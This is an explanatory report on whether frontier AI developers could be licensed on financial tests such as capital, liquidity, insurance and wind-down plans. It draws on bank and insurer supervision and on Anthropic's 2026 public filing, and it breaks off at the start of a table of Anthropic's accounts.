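# Financial licensing conditions for organisations that train frontier AI models

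## What a financial condition on AI training would be

A financial condition on AI training is a financial requirement that a developer would have to meet before a government allowed it to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer might have to show that its owners had put in a minimum of their own money, that it could pay its bills for the length of the project, that it carried insurance against harm to outsiders, or that it had set aside funds for closing down. Governments have long placed conditions like these on banks and insurers. No government is known to place them on organisations that train AI, and the people who have proposed licences for such training have mostly been concerned with the safety of the models.

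### Training runs and licences

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers and can do nothing useful. During training, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers, usually so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes the result as a program that can help write software and pass the bar exam. Carrying out this process once is called a training run, and it can take several months. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model for a small fraction of what it cost to make.

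Legislators usually identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations, and California's law applies from 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

A developer pays for a training run before earning any income from it, and may never earn any. Many developers also rent their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so a developer can finish a run owning little besides the model's weights.

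A licence is official permission that someone must obtain before doing something. Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot start a training run until an authority has examined and approved its application, and the authority can later withdraw its approval. Governments also have milder tools. Under a registration rule, the developer notifies an authority and can then start. Under an audit rule, it can start without approval, and an independent examiner checks at some point whether it followed the required safety practices. If liability is the only rule, the developer can start without telling anyone, but a court may order it to pay if the model later causes damage.

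Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, traces the support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for a rule that applies only after they have happened. Liability is such a rule, but its more important weakness here is that a court's award is worth only as much as the defendant can pay. A firm with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has too little reason to take care.

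### The 2023 proposal

The idea of licensing frontier AI took shape in 2023, when OpenAI publicly called for licences on powerful models and witnesses recommended them to the US Congress. The fullest early statement came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that regulation needed ways to set safety standards, show governments what developers were doing, and make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest compliance option they considered.

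They distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. Release licences are familiar from other industries, such as the approval a drug company needs to sell a medicine. They thought a release licence might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before its release, staff can use it internally for months, and some developers may never intend to release one. As precedents for licensing development, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, and the American programme that requires laboratories to register and accept inspections before they handle certain dangerous pathogens.

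*Frontier AI Regulation* argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warns that regulation can entrench companies that are already large. A shorter summary with the same title, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, leaves open whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now" and what part liability in the courts should play.

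The white paper's examples of conditions for a development licence were security measures against theft of the model, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. The proposal mentions money in two places, as fines for developers that break the rules and as possible subsidies for small developers that struggle with the cost of compliance. It also uses finance as a precedent several times, naming banking among the industries that need a licence and citing European banking law to show that an authority can take a licence away. It adopts this power to revoke a licence, but not the financial tests that come with a banking licence.

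### Safety conditions and financial conditions

A financial condition concerns the developer's money, such as a requirement to hold enough cash for six months of running costs. An inspector would check it by reading accounts and contracts. A safety condition concerns the model and how the developer handles it, so checking a rule that only named staff can reach the weights, for example, would mean looking at computer systems.

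Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the organisation that carries it out. Many safety conditions fit a particular training run or model, but financial conditions fit the organisation, because the same pool of money has to cover liabilities from every model it trains, and a loss on one product leaves less to cover the others.

As of November 2026, no jurisdiction is known to require capital, solvency or insurance before frontier training. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the EU's code of practice and the laws or bills of five US states, and found that they were converging on duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Proposals for licences follow the same pattern. ControlAI, a campaign group, would license runs above 10^25 operations if the applicant presents plans for reducing risk, including procedures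 for shutting down a dangerous AI system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in Congress in September 2026, lists model reviews, a pause and criminal penalties, but no financial test. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the federal executive has ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The sums of money in the state laws mostly measure a developer's size. California's law, for example, covers developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which does not show whether they could pay for the damage they cause.

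The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) comes close to a financial test in its wording. The bill, which would mostly license the operation of high-risk systems rather than their training, would let the secretary of state refuse an applicant whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command public confidence. New York's banking law has a nearly identical sentence for small lenders, except that its list opens with "financial responsibility". The AI bill seems to adapt the wording of a financial licence, replacing financial responsibility with ethics. Applicants would pay fees in proportion to their size and risk, but these would cover the cost of administering the law and would not compensate anyone for harm.

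### Capital, liquidity and solvency

Capital, liquidity and solvency are the main accounting terms used in financial conditions. Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes. It is the owners' money, and it takes losses before anyone else's does. Liquidity is the cash, and assets the firm can quickly turn into cash, available to pay bills as they fall due. A firm is solvent when its assets are worth more than its liabilities, though insurers must by law hold a margin above that.

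Take an imaginary developer with assets of 100 and debts of 90. The units could be millions or billions of dollars.

| What it owns | | What it owes, and what is left | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | Loan secured on the data centres | 70 |
| Payments due from customers | 15 | Unpaid suppliers | 20 |
| Data centres and chips | 80 | Capital | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

The capital of 10 is the difference between what this developer owns and what it owes, rather than a sum of cash set aside. Most of what the developer owns is buildings and chips. If those lose 10 in value, the owners' stake is gone, but the lender and suppliers can still, on paper, recover everything they are owed. Any further loss falls on the lender and suppliers.

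This developer can be solvent and still unable to pay its bills. Suppose it has 5 in cash and a supplier's bill for 8 falls due on Friday. Its customers will not pay for another two months, and it cannot sell a data centre in time. It therefore defaults, even though its assets exceed its debts by 10.

A developer can also be insolvent and still able to pay its bills. Suppose instead that a better generation of chips arrives and the data centres drop in value from 80 to 60. The developer now has assets of 80 and debts of 90, so its capital is minus 10 and it is insolvent. If an optimistic lender then advances it 25, its cash rises from 5 to 30 and it can pay its bills for some time. Its capital is still minus 10, because the loan raises its assets to 105 and its debts to 115. Selling 25 of new shares instead would have raised only its assets, lifting its capital to 15.

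A regulator that checked only a developer's cash would pass an insolvent developer with money in the bank, and might fail a solvent one that was temporarily short of cash. If it checked only capital, it could miss that a solvent developer was unable to pay a bill due within days.

### What the money would be for

Whether a financial condition is well designed depends on its purpose, and a government might impose one for any of three reasons.

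One is compensation for third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are neither the developer's customers nor its investors. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer, so it has no contract to rely on and had no chance to charge for the risk. A minimum capital requirement helps by leaving something to collect, but it helps less than the required amount suggests. If a court orders the developer in the table to pay victims 25, its debts rise to 115 against assets of 100. The lender has first claim on the data centres and takes its 70, which leaves 30 for suppliers and victims, who together are owed 45. The victims get about 17 of their 25. If the data centres fetch only 40 in a forced sale, the lender takes all of that and claims the missing 30 alongside the suppliers and victims. The remaining assets of 20 must then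 meet claims of 75, and the victims get less than 7.

Insurance money comes from outside the developer, so a policy that covered the full 25 would pay the victims however much the data centres sold for. A bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the developer does not, has the same advantage, as does a fund to which several developers contribute.

A government might also want a safe stop, which means the developer has enough money to finish the safety work on a model and to halt in good order if the project fails. Most of the safety conditions in the proposals cost money month after month. Smith would have developers monitor their models' inputs and outputs for as long as the models are in use, and protect the weights against spies and dishonest staff. A developer that can no longer pay its security team cannot keep those promises, and one that is running short of money has a reason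 to cut testing and release early to bring in revenue. The suitable conditions are a reserve of liquid assets and a test, before the run begins, of whether earnings and committed funding will cover the run. Capital in the form of chips does little for this purpose, as Friday's bill shows.

The remaining purpose is an orderly failure, in which customers, lenders and the public lose as little as possible when a developer collapses. Businesses that have built products on a model need time to move to another, and a government may come under pressure to rescue a developer that too many of them depend on. A wind-down plan, which is a funded plan for ending operations without public money, addresses this directly. Continuing supervision gives the authority a chance to start the plan while there is still money to carry it out. Capital also protects lenders, because it absorbs losses before they do,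 but it is doubtful that a licence should protect them. They chose the risk, and most can assess a developer's finances and charge interest to match.

| Condition | Purpose it mainly serves | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Compensation; also protects lenders | May consist of assets that nobody can sell quickly |
| Insurance, bond or shared fund | Compensation | Pays for harm, not for wages or security |
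| Funding test and liquid reserve | Safe stop | Too small for large claims, and running costs use it up |
| Wind-down plan and supervision | Orderly failure; also a safe stop | Leaves victims of a large accident unpaid unless other money exists |

One objection to the comparison with banks is that the risks differ. Banks hold capital because they take deposits and make loans, so one bank's losses spread to others, while the people most worried about frontier AI fear mass death or a loss of human control. No reserve could pay for those outcomes, and there might be no one left to compensate. Compensation is more workable for harms that a court could put a price on. Several of the state measures that CSIS compared set their threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a sufficiently capitalised or insured developer could pay a claim of $1 billion. The case for a safe stop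 doesn't depend on the comparison with banks, because testing, monitoring and guarding a model cost money for as long as the model exists.

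## How banks and insurers are licensed on their finances

Banks and insurers are licensed in much the same way. An authority examines the applicant's plan and the people behind it, decides how much of their own money they must put in, and then keeps checking the firm for as long as it operates. This continuing oversight of whether a firm can bear losses and pay what it owes is called prudential supervision.

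### Opening a bank

A new American bank needs a charter and approval for deposit insurance. The charter is its licence, issued by a state or by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. Deposit insurance comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. The FDIC sets out most of its financial tests in *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), a handbook for people who want to start a bank.

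Since 1935 the law has required the FDIC to weigh a fixed list of factors, including the bank's financial condition, the adequacy of its capital, its earnings prospects, the character and fitness of its managers, and the risk it poses to the insurance fund. A new bank has no record to inspect, so FDIC staff assume that its success will depend largely on its managers, its capital and its business plan.

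The business plan covers the bank's first three years, with quarterly projections of its balance sheet, income and capital. The organisers must show how these would change if interest rates moved, costs overran or growth differed from the forecast. Applicants that intend to do only one or two kinds of business must also explain what they would do if the plan failed, which may include liquidating the bank themselves. After opening, the bank must stay within the plan for three years and notify its supervisor before any material change.

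The FDIC expects a new bank to have at least five directors and a full-time chief executive. Anyone who will own more than 10 percent of the bank must file a separate application, according to *FDIC's De Novo Handbook* in the National Law Review.

The FDIC sets a minimum starting capital for each applicant according to its size, activities and business model, and requires more when a proposal is novel or unusually risky. It also expects every new bank to keep a minimum leverage ratio, which is tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money and retained profits) divided by total assets. The ratio must be at least 8 percent for the first three years, and the organisers may not assume that they will raise more money during that period.

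*De Novo Community Bank Formation*, a position paper from the ICBA, a trade association of small American banks, explains that a new bank must open with capital equal to 8 percent of the assets it expects to have three years later. A bank that plans to reach $200 million in assets therefore needs $16 million in capital on its first day, even if it has only $50 million in assets during its first year. If it also expects to lose $3 million before turning a profit, it needs about $19 million, because losses reduce capital.

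The ordinary minimum leverage ratio is 4 percent, according to the copy of the FDIC's capital rule on CustomsMobile, so a new bank has to meet twice that. The difference is smaller for established small banks that choose a simplified regime, in which they meet one leverage ratio and skip the more complicated calculations described below. The FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026) announced a cut in that ratio from 9 percent to 8.

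How long the higher requirement should last is disputed. In 2009, after young banks had failed in disproportionate numbers, the FDIC extended its special regime for new banks from three years to seven. It later went back to three, according to the law firm Vedder Price's *Phoenix Rising*. The ICBA considers even the three-year rule a heavy burden where investors are scarce, and would let new banks start at 6 percent. Congress has moved in the same direction. The housing bill that committee leaders agreed in June 2026 included a pilot giving new banks two years to phase in federal capital requirements, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senate, House committee leaders reach agreement on housing bill* (2026). The bill became law in July, with provisions on forming new banks. The argument for the FDIC's approach is that a young bank has almost no profits to absorb a mistake, and the organisers'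 projections are the only evidence of how large the mistake might be.

Applications received after 15 August 2026 go through two phases. In its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), the FDIC promises qualifying applicants a contingent authorisation within 120 days and final approval within the following 12 months. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), FDIC staff start background checks on directors and senior executives within 30 days and interview the organisers within 90. The organisers then raise their capital, sign their contracts and write their risk policies, and examiners inspect the bank 30 days before it opens. Davis Polk stresses that the FDIC has changed the timetable but not relaxed the tests. Approved banks must also meet continuing conditions, including annual audits and a fidelity bond, which insures against theft or fraud,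 mainly by the bank's own staff.

### Calculating a capital ratio

Once a bank opens, it has to meet rules that most countries base on the Basel III standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed these standards after the 2008 financial crisis. National authorities write them into their own law, often with changes.

The main calculation accounts for some assets being riskier than others. The rules give each type of asset a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the asset's value by that weight. The example below applies the standard American weights to an imaginary bank with $200 million in assets.

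| Asset | Value ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and US government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Sound home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Business loans | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **130** |

The bank must have total capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which comes to $10.4 million. Common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits after certain deductions, must be at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital, which includes common equity and can also include some preferred shares, must be at least 6 percent. The rest can be long-term debt that the bank repays only after its depositors and other ordinary creditors.

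Basel III adds a buffer of 2.5 percent in common equity, which takes the total to 10.5 percent, or $13.65 million. A bank that uses part of the buffer can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. National authorities can add a further buffer of up to 2.5 percent during credit booms, and the world's largest banks must also meet a capital surcharge.

Suppose the imaginary bank has $14 million of common equity. Its risk-weighted ratio is 14 divided by 130, or 10.8 percent, so it passes with the buffer intact. Its leverage ratio is 14 divided by 200, or 7 percent. That would be comfortable for an established bank but below the 8 percent required of a bank in its first three years.

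Suppose business borrowers default and the bank loses $5 million. Capital falls to $9 million, risk-weighted assets fall to $125 million, and the ratio drops to 7.2 percent. The bank still owns $9 million more than it owes, but American law now classes it as undercapitalised. It must submit a plan for restoring its capital, and its supervisor limits its growth. If its tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, about $3.9 million here, the authorities must normally take it over within 90 days, a rule meant to close banks while they still have some capital.

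The leverage ratio treats a government bond and a business loan alike, so it still works when the risk weights are wrong. Basel III sets the minimum at 3 percent, using a broad measure of assets that includes some commitments outside the balance sheet. The largest American banks must meet that version as well as the 4 percent one. The risk weights may soon change in the United States. The agencies proposed new risk-based capital rules in March 2026, and the FDIC chairman, Travis Hill, expected to finish the process quickly after receiving comments.

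### Cash for thirty days

A firm with enough capital can still run out of cash. Basel III's liquidity coverage ratio therefore requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets, mainly government bonds, to cover its net cash outflows over 30 days of severe stress.

The calculation depends on assumptions about how much different customers would withdraw during the month. The imaginary bank has $180 million of deposits. Households with fully insured accounts hold $100 million, and the Basel standard assumes they withdraw 5 percent, or $5 million. It assumes withdrawals of 10 percent, or $4 million, from the $40 million of less stable household deposits, and 40 percent, or $16 million, from the $40 million that companies hold as spare cash. The total outflow is $25 million. If borrowers owe the bank $10 million during the month, it may subtract half of that from the outflow, because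 it will want to keep lending to its customers. The net outflow is then $20 million. The bank has $20 million in cash and government bonds, so its ratio is exactly 100 percent, the minimum.

If the companies withdrew everything in the first week, the same bank would be $24 million worse off than the standard assumes. American regulators apply the ratio only to large banks, so a real bank this small would not have to calculate it.

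### Ratings and early intervention

Ratios describe a bank on one date, using figures the bank has prepared itself. American supervisors also rely on the judgement of examiners, who visit the bank and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 on six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The system is usually called CAMELS, after the components' initials. Examiners also give the bank an overall rating, called the composite. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that more than 8,500 institutions are rated and describes the ratings as highly confidential.

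The earnings component is the closest thing in bank supervision to a continuing test of profitability. According to a proposal published in the Federal Register (2026) by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies, examiners consider the level, trend, stability and sources of earnings, how well the bank forecasts its income and costs, and whether it can build capital from retained profits. A bank rated 1 earns more than enough to support its operations and capital. A bank rated 4 does not earn enough to support them and may have intermittent losses, while a bank rated 5 has losses that threaten its survival by depleting its capital.

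Supervisors care about a bank's profits because banks ordinarily use them to replace capital after a loss. An unprofitable bank depends on investors, who may be least willing to help when the bank is in trouble. A poor earnings rating doesn't close a bank by itself. New banks usually lose money at first, which is one reason their starting capital has to be so high.

An overall rating of 4 means that failure is "a distinct possibility", and a 5 means that it is highly probable. Well before that point, a bank with a poor rating can lose the right to expand without prior approval. The FFIEC also cites research by Kupiec and colleagues in which banks lent much less after being downgraded.

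The system is in the middle of its first major revision since 1996. Under the existing version, examiners give management "special consideration" in the overall rating, and the agencies found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. Banks complained that examiners marked them down over paperwork. The proposal would remove the special consideration. For faults in risk management, it would generally reserve a management rating of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create a material financial risk. In *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, Campbell (2026) reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the term was undefined. The FFIEC conceded that managers might neglect some controls under the new system, and it cited research by Correia and colleagues showing that the existing ratings give more information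 about coming failures than balance sheets alone. It still judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

The FFIEC (2026) finalised its revisions to the CAMELS rating system on 4 December 2026, keeping the six components. The revisions are a recommendation, which each agency must adopt for itself. OCC examiners will use the older version until the OCC does so, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

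Supervisors also need legal power to act on what they find. Federal law lets them order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, a phrase that the OCC and FDIC defined in a rule effective from November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), the practice must depart from prudent standards. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The agencies can therefore intervene before any money is lost, but they need evidence that a loss is likely.

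### An insurer's reserves and capital

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so nobody knows exactly how much it owes. Supervisors therefore ask it to hold reserves to cover the claims it expects, and capital in case that estimate is too low.

In the European Union, insurers need authorisation under Solvency II, a law that has applied since 2016. The applicant submits a plan stating which risks it will insure and how much of them it will pass on to other insurers. The plan includes forecast balance sheets and capital requirements for three years, the same period as the business plan the FDIC requires. Supervisors check that the managers are competent and honest and that owners with 10 percent or more are suitable. Most general insurers need at least €2.7 million in starting capital, or €4 million if they sell liability cover. In the United States,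 each state licenses insurers and sets its own minimum.

Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 home policies, each with a 4 percent chance of a $10,000 claim in the coming year. It expects 4,000 claims costing $40 million in total, which is its basic reserve. This example leaves out the risk margin that Solvency II also requires, which is roughly the extra payment another insurer would want for taking over the policies.

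Solvency II then sets a solvency capital requirement, which is enough capital for the insurer to survive a year of losses so large that they are expected only once in 200 years. If claims were independent, their number would exceed about 4,160 only once in 200 years, so the insurer would need just $1.6 million beyond its reserve. Real insurers need much more, because one storm damages thousands of homes at once, investments can fall in value, and the 4 percent estimate may be wrong. The standard formula has separate charges for these risks and combines them on the assumption that they won't all go badly in the same year. This example assumes the result is $20 million.

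There is also a lower minimum, set to cover losses of a size expected in about three years out of 20. The law keeps it between 25 and 45 percent of the main requirement, so for this insurer it must be between $5 million and $9 million. This example uses $7 million.

If the insurer has $64 million in assets and $40 million in reserves, its capital is $24 million and it passes both tests. If a bad year reduces its capital to $18 million, it falls below the main requirement. It then has two months to give its supervisor a realistic recovery plan and six months to make up the shortfall, although the supervisor can allow longer. If capital falls to $6 million, below the minimum, the insurer has one month to submit a short-term plan and three months to recover. If it fails, it loses its authorisation while it still has $6 million more than it expects to pay in claims.

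American states use a different formula, called risk-based capital, which is maintained by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body that coordinates state regulators. The formula also requires capital for investments, unpaid claims, new policies and catastrophes. Regulators compare the insurer's capital with half of the result, called the authorised control level. If the formula also produced $20 million for the imaginary insurer, the authorised control level would be $10 million and the steps would look like this.

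| Action level | Percentage of authorised control level | Capital in the example | Consequence of falling below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 200% | $20 million | The insurer must submit a plan to improve its finances |
| Regulatory action | 150% | $15 million | The regulator also examines the insurer and orders corrections |
| Authorised control | 100% | $10 million | The regulator may take control |
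| Mandatory control | 70% | $7 million | The regulator must take control, with limited exceptions |

The four levels give a regulator options between doing nothing and closing the firm, which a single threshold would not. They also leave less room for delay, because the regulator has little choice at the last level.

### Why the public demands capital

Customers are badly placed to avoid weak banks and insurers without government checks. Few people can read a bank's accounts, and an insurance customer may need the company to pay a claim 20 years after choosing it.

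Deposit insurance further weakens customers' incentive to check whether a bank is sound. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer, per bank and type of account. The insurance prevents runs, because insured customers need not rush to withdraw, but it also lets a weak bank attract deposits as easily as a strong one and lend them recklessly. The owners keep the profit if the loans pay off, while the insurance fund bears any losses beyond the owners' capital. Requiring more capital makes the owners risk more of their own money before the fund has to cover losses.

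Insurance works similarly. American states have guaranty associations that pay the customers of a failed insurer, commonly up to about $300,000 for a property or liability claim. The associations usually collect the money afterwards from surviving insurers, who may pass some of it on to customers and taxpayers. Because prudent insurers pay for the failures of reckless ones, they have their own reason to want strict supervision.

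Nobody has promised to compensate people harmed by a frontier AI developer, and there is no compensation fund for capital requirements to protect. The banking argument for capital therefore applies only partly to AI developers. The argument would apply more directly if governments created a public fund for AI damage.

### Where the rules failed

In 2008 many large banks failed or needed rescuing although they had met their capital requirements. Part of the problem was that the rules gave highly rated mortgage securities a weight as low as 20 percent, so a bank needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of them. The ratings relied heavily on records from years in which American house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the country, supposedly separate securities made losses at the same time. At the insurer AIG, state regulators supervised the insurance subsidiaries, but another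 part of the group had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without the reserves an insurer would need. The US government committed about $182 billion to keep AIG going, though it eventually recovered its money.

Basel III was the main response. The Committee raised the common equity minimum from 2 to 4.5 percent, added the buffers, and introduced the leverage and liquidity ratios. The United States also began annual stress tests and required large banks to write resolution plans for their own failure.

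Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. It had invested technology companies' deposits in long-term government-backed bonds, whose value fell when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrecognised losses on bonds it intended to keep were about $15 billion, against total capital of about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value these bonds at cost, so its capital ratios looked healthy. Most of its customers' deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. On 15 March the Swiss authorities confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

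The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023, found fault with the rules and the supervisors. Regulators had exempted banks of its type from the full liquidity ratio in 2019, and the review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short of the earlier requirement in December 2022. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, around three times the average for similar banks, but had not forced it to fix them.

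The authorities protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit, and charged the cost to other banks. In July 2023 the agencies proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, but they never completed that rule. The 2026 changes to ratings and enforcement, by contrast, will give less weight to findings on governance and risk management unless they create a material financial risk. Some of the 31 findings concerned those subjects. The FFIEC argued in its May proposal that attention to immaterial process issues could have kept real financial risks from showing up in ratings. The bank's failure partly supports both that argument and the concern that governance findings should not be discounted, since supervisors noticed many problems but did not press hard on the danger that destroyed the bank.

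### What the calculations depend on

The failures were expensive, but the rules produce usable results in ordinary years because banking and insurance have features that many other industries lack.

The method depends partly on having a large number of similar, mostly independent risks. Suppose another insurer has only 100 customers, each with the same 4 percent chance of a claim as the home insurer's customers, but with claims of $10 million. Its expected cost is also $40 million, but a year with ten claims, costing $100 million, is about as likely for it as a year with 4,160 claims is for the home insurer. It would need about $60 million of capital above its reserve, compared with $1.6 million for the home insurer. With a single customer the method fails, because the insurer pays either the full claim or nothing.

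The 4 percent also has to be estimated. Insurers can count house fires over many decades, and banks can count defaults on millions of loans, but nobody has 200 comparable years of data, so the once-in-200-years figure is an extrapolation. Regulators take the losses of a few decades, assume a probability distribution for the rare ones, and calculate the figure from it. This is reasonable for storms and bond prices, within limits, and the mortgage losses of 2008 showed those limits.

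Capital is also only as reliable as the valuation of the assets behind it. Government bonds have a market price, and a borrower's payments give some evidence of what a loan is worth. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts show that valuation can be a problem even for bonds with a quoted price. Bank rules deduct goodwill and most other intangible assets from capital because they may be worth little when a bank fails. The weights of an AI model are also intangible, and a competitor's release can make them nearly worthless within months.

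Finally, supervisors need time to act between the first warning and the collapse. They usually have it with insurers, because claims arrive slowly and policyholders cannot all demand their money at once. They often have it with banks when the trouble comes from bad loans, but they may not in a run, as when Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

Banks must hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, mistakes and lawsuits, as well as against bad loans and falling markets. The largest operational losses are rare and differ from bank to bank. For some years, large banks could estimate the capital they needed for this risk with their own statistical models, but the results varied too much to compare, and in 2017 the Basel Committee decided to abolish the models. The replacement sets the requirement largely by the bank's size,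 using a measure of its income. It requires capital equal to 12 percent of the first €1 billion of that measure, 15 percent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that, and then adjusts the result for larger banks using their losses over the previous ten years.

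## How frontier AI developers earn and spend

Frontier AI developers get their money from customers, who pay to use their models, and from investors, rather than from deposits or insurance premiums. For years, outsiders had to judge these finances mostly from leaks and estimates. That changed on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a stand-alone developer, meaning that its models are its main business. Its accounts are the best public evidence of the finances that a licence would have to test.

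### Where the money comes from

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer that charges for use sets a price per million tokens, usually higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. For example, at prices of $5 for reading and $25 for writing, a programming task in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs the customer $1.50.

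A subscription instead charges a fixed monthly fee, often around $20 for an individual, and limits usage. The income is steadier, but the developer's costs still depend on use. A subscriber who ran 14 of those programming tasks in a month would have used $21 worth of tokens at the list price.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use. They accounted for about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to those that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

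Customer spending can also jump. In September 2026, Anthropic's customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier, judging by the retention figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Such growth is good for the company but makes supervision harder, because there is no normal year to use as a baseline.

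Developers also sell through cloud companies. A business that already rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude from the same marketplace, and the cloud company keeps a share of the price. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes this way, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The same three companies supply much of Anthropic's computing power, own stakes in it and sell competing models or services, so a dispute with one of them could hurt its sales, computing supply and funding at once. Nolan also reports that the five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5 to 7 percent of the year's revenue came from customers that Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies. A strict safety condition would remove that income.

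Advertising is a newer source of income for stand-alone developers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. For Google and Meta, advertising is the main business, and they use their models largely in-house, to answer searches or to choose what people see on a social network. Outsiders can't tell how much of these companies' advertising revenue the models produced. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with technology companies that can rely on advertising income. Google's profits can absorb a loss on a training run that a stand-alone developer would have to cover from its own funds.

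### What the money goes on

Computing power is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on it in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) attributes $2.4 billion of this to serving paying customers. This work, called inference, runs the finished model to answer requests, so its cost grows with use. The site estimates that free access took at most $640 million more, and that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. These divisions are rough because Anthropic runs everything on one shared pool of chips.

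Spending on training and research covers experiments, abandoned runs and testing as well as the final run that produces each model. Developers also pay for the next model before they know how well the last one will sell.

After paying the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Tom's Hardware also estimates that partner fees and marketing reduce that to about 66 cents. The site cautions that Anthropic had more demand than its computers could meet, and this shortage may have held serving costs down.

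People disagree about what these margins mean. Some think the business is already sound, because each sale more than covers its cost and training is an investment that the developer could reduce. Others count training as a running cost, because customers leave when a rival's model is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a largely favourable commentary, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a dip in the quality of its models relative to its rivals', which supports the second view. The first view is still useful for a safe stop, because a developer that halted training could live on revenue from its existing customers for a while, though probably not for long.

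Staff are a smaller cost, but paying them partly in shares complicates the accounts. Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees at the end of September, leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions when it reports an "adjusted" profit. Share-based pay uses no cash, so a liquidity test can reasonably ignore it. But each new share reduces the existing owners' percentage stake in the company, so a test of whether the business earns more than it spends should count it as a cost.

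The last large item is the purchase commitment, a contract to buy computing capacity over future years that the developer must pay for in whole or part even if demand falls. Data centres take a long time to build, and Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how many customers it will have. It pays for idle machines if it guesses too high, and must rent capacity at short notice if it guesses too low. It had to rent this way in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that cost significantly more than the same capacity under its long contracts.

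### Anthropic's accounts

Whether Anthropic made money in the first half of 2026 depends on which line of the accounts one reads. Nolan reports all of them.

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result ($ billion) |
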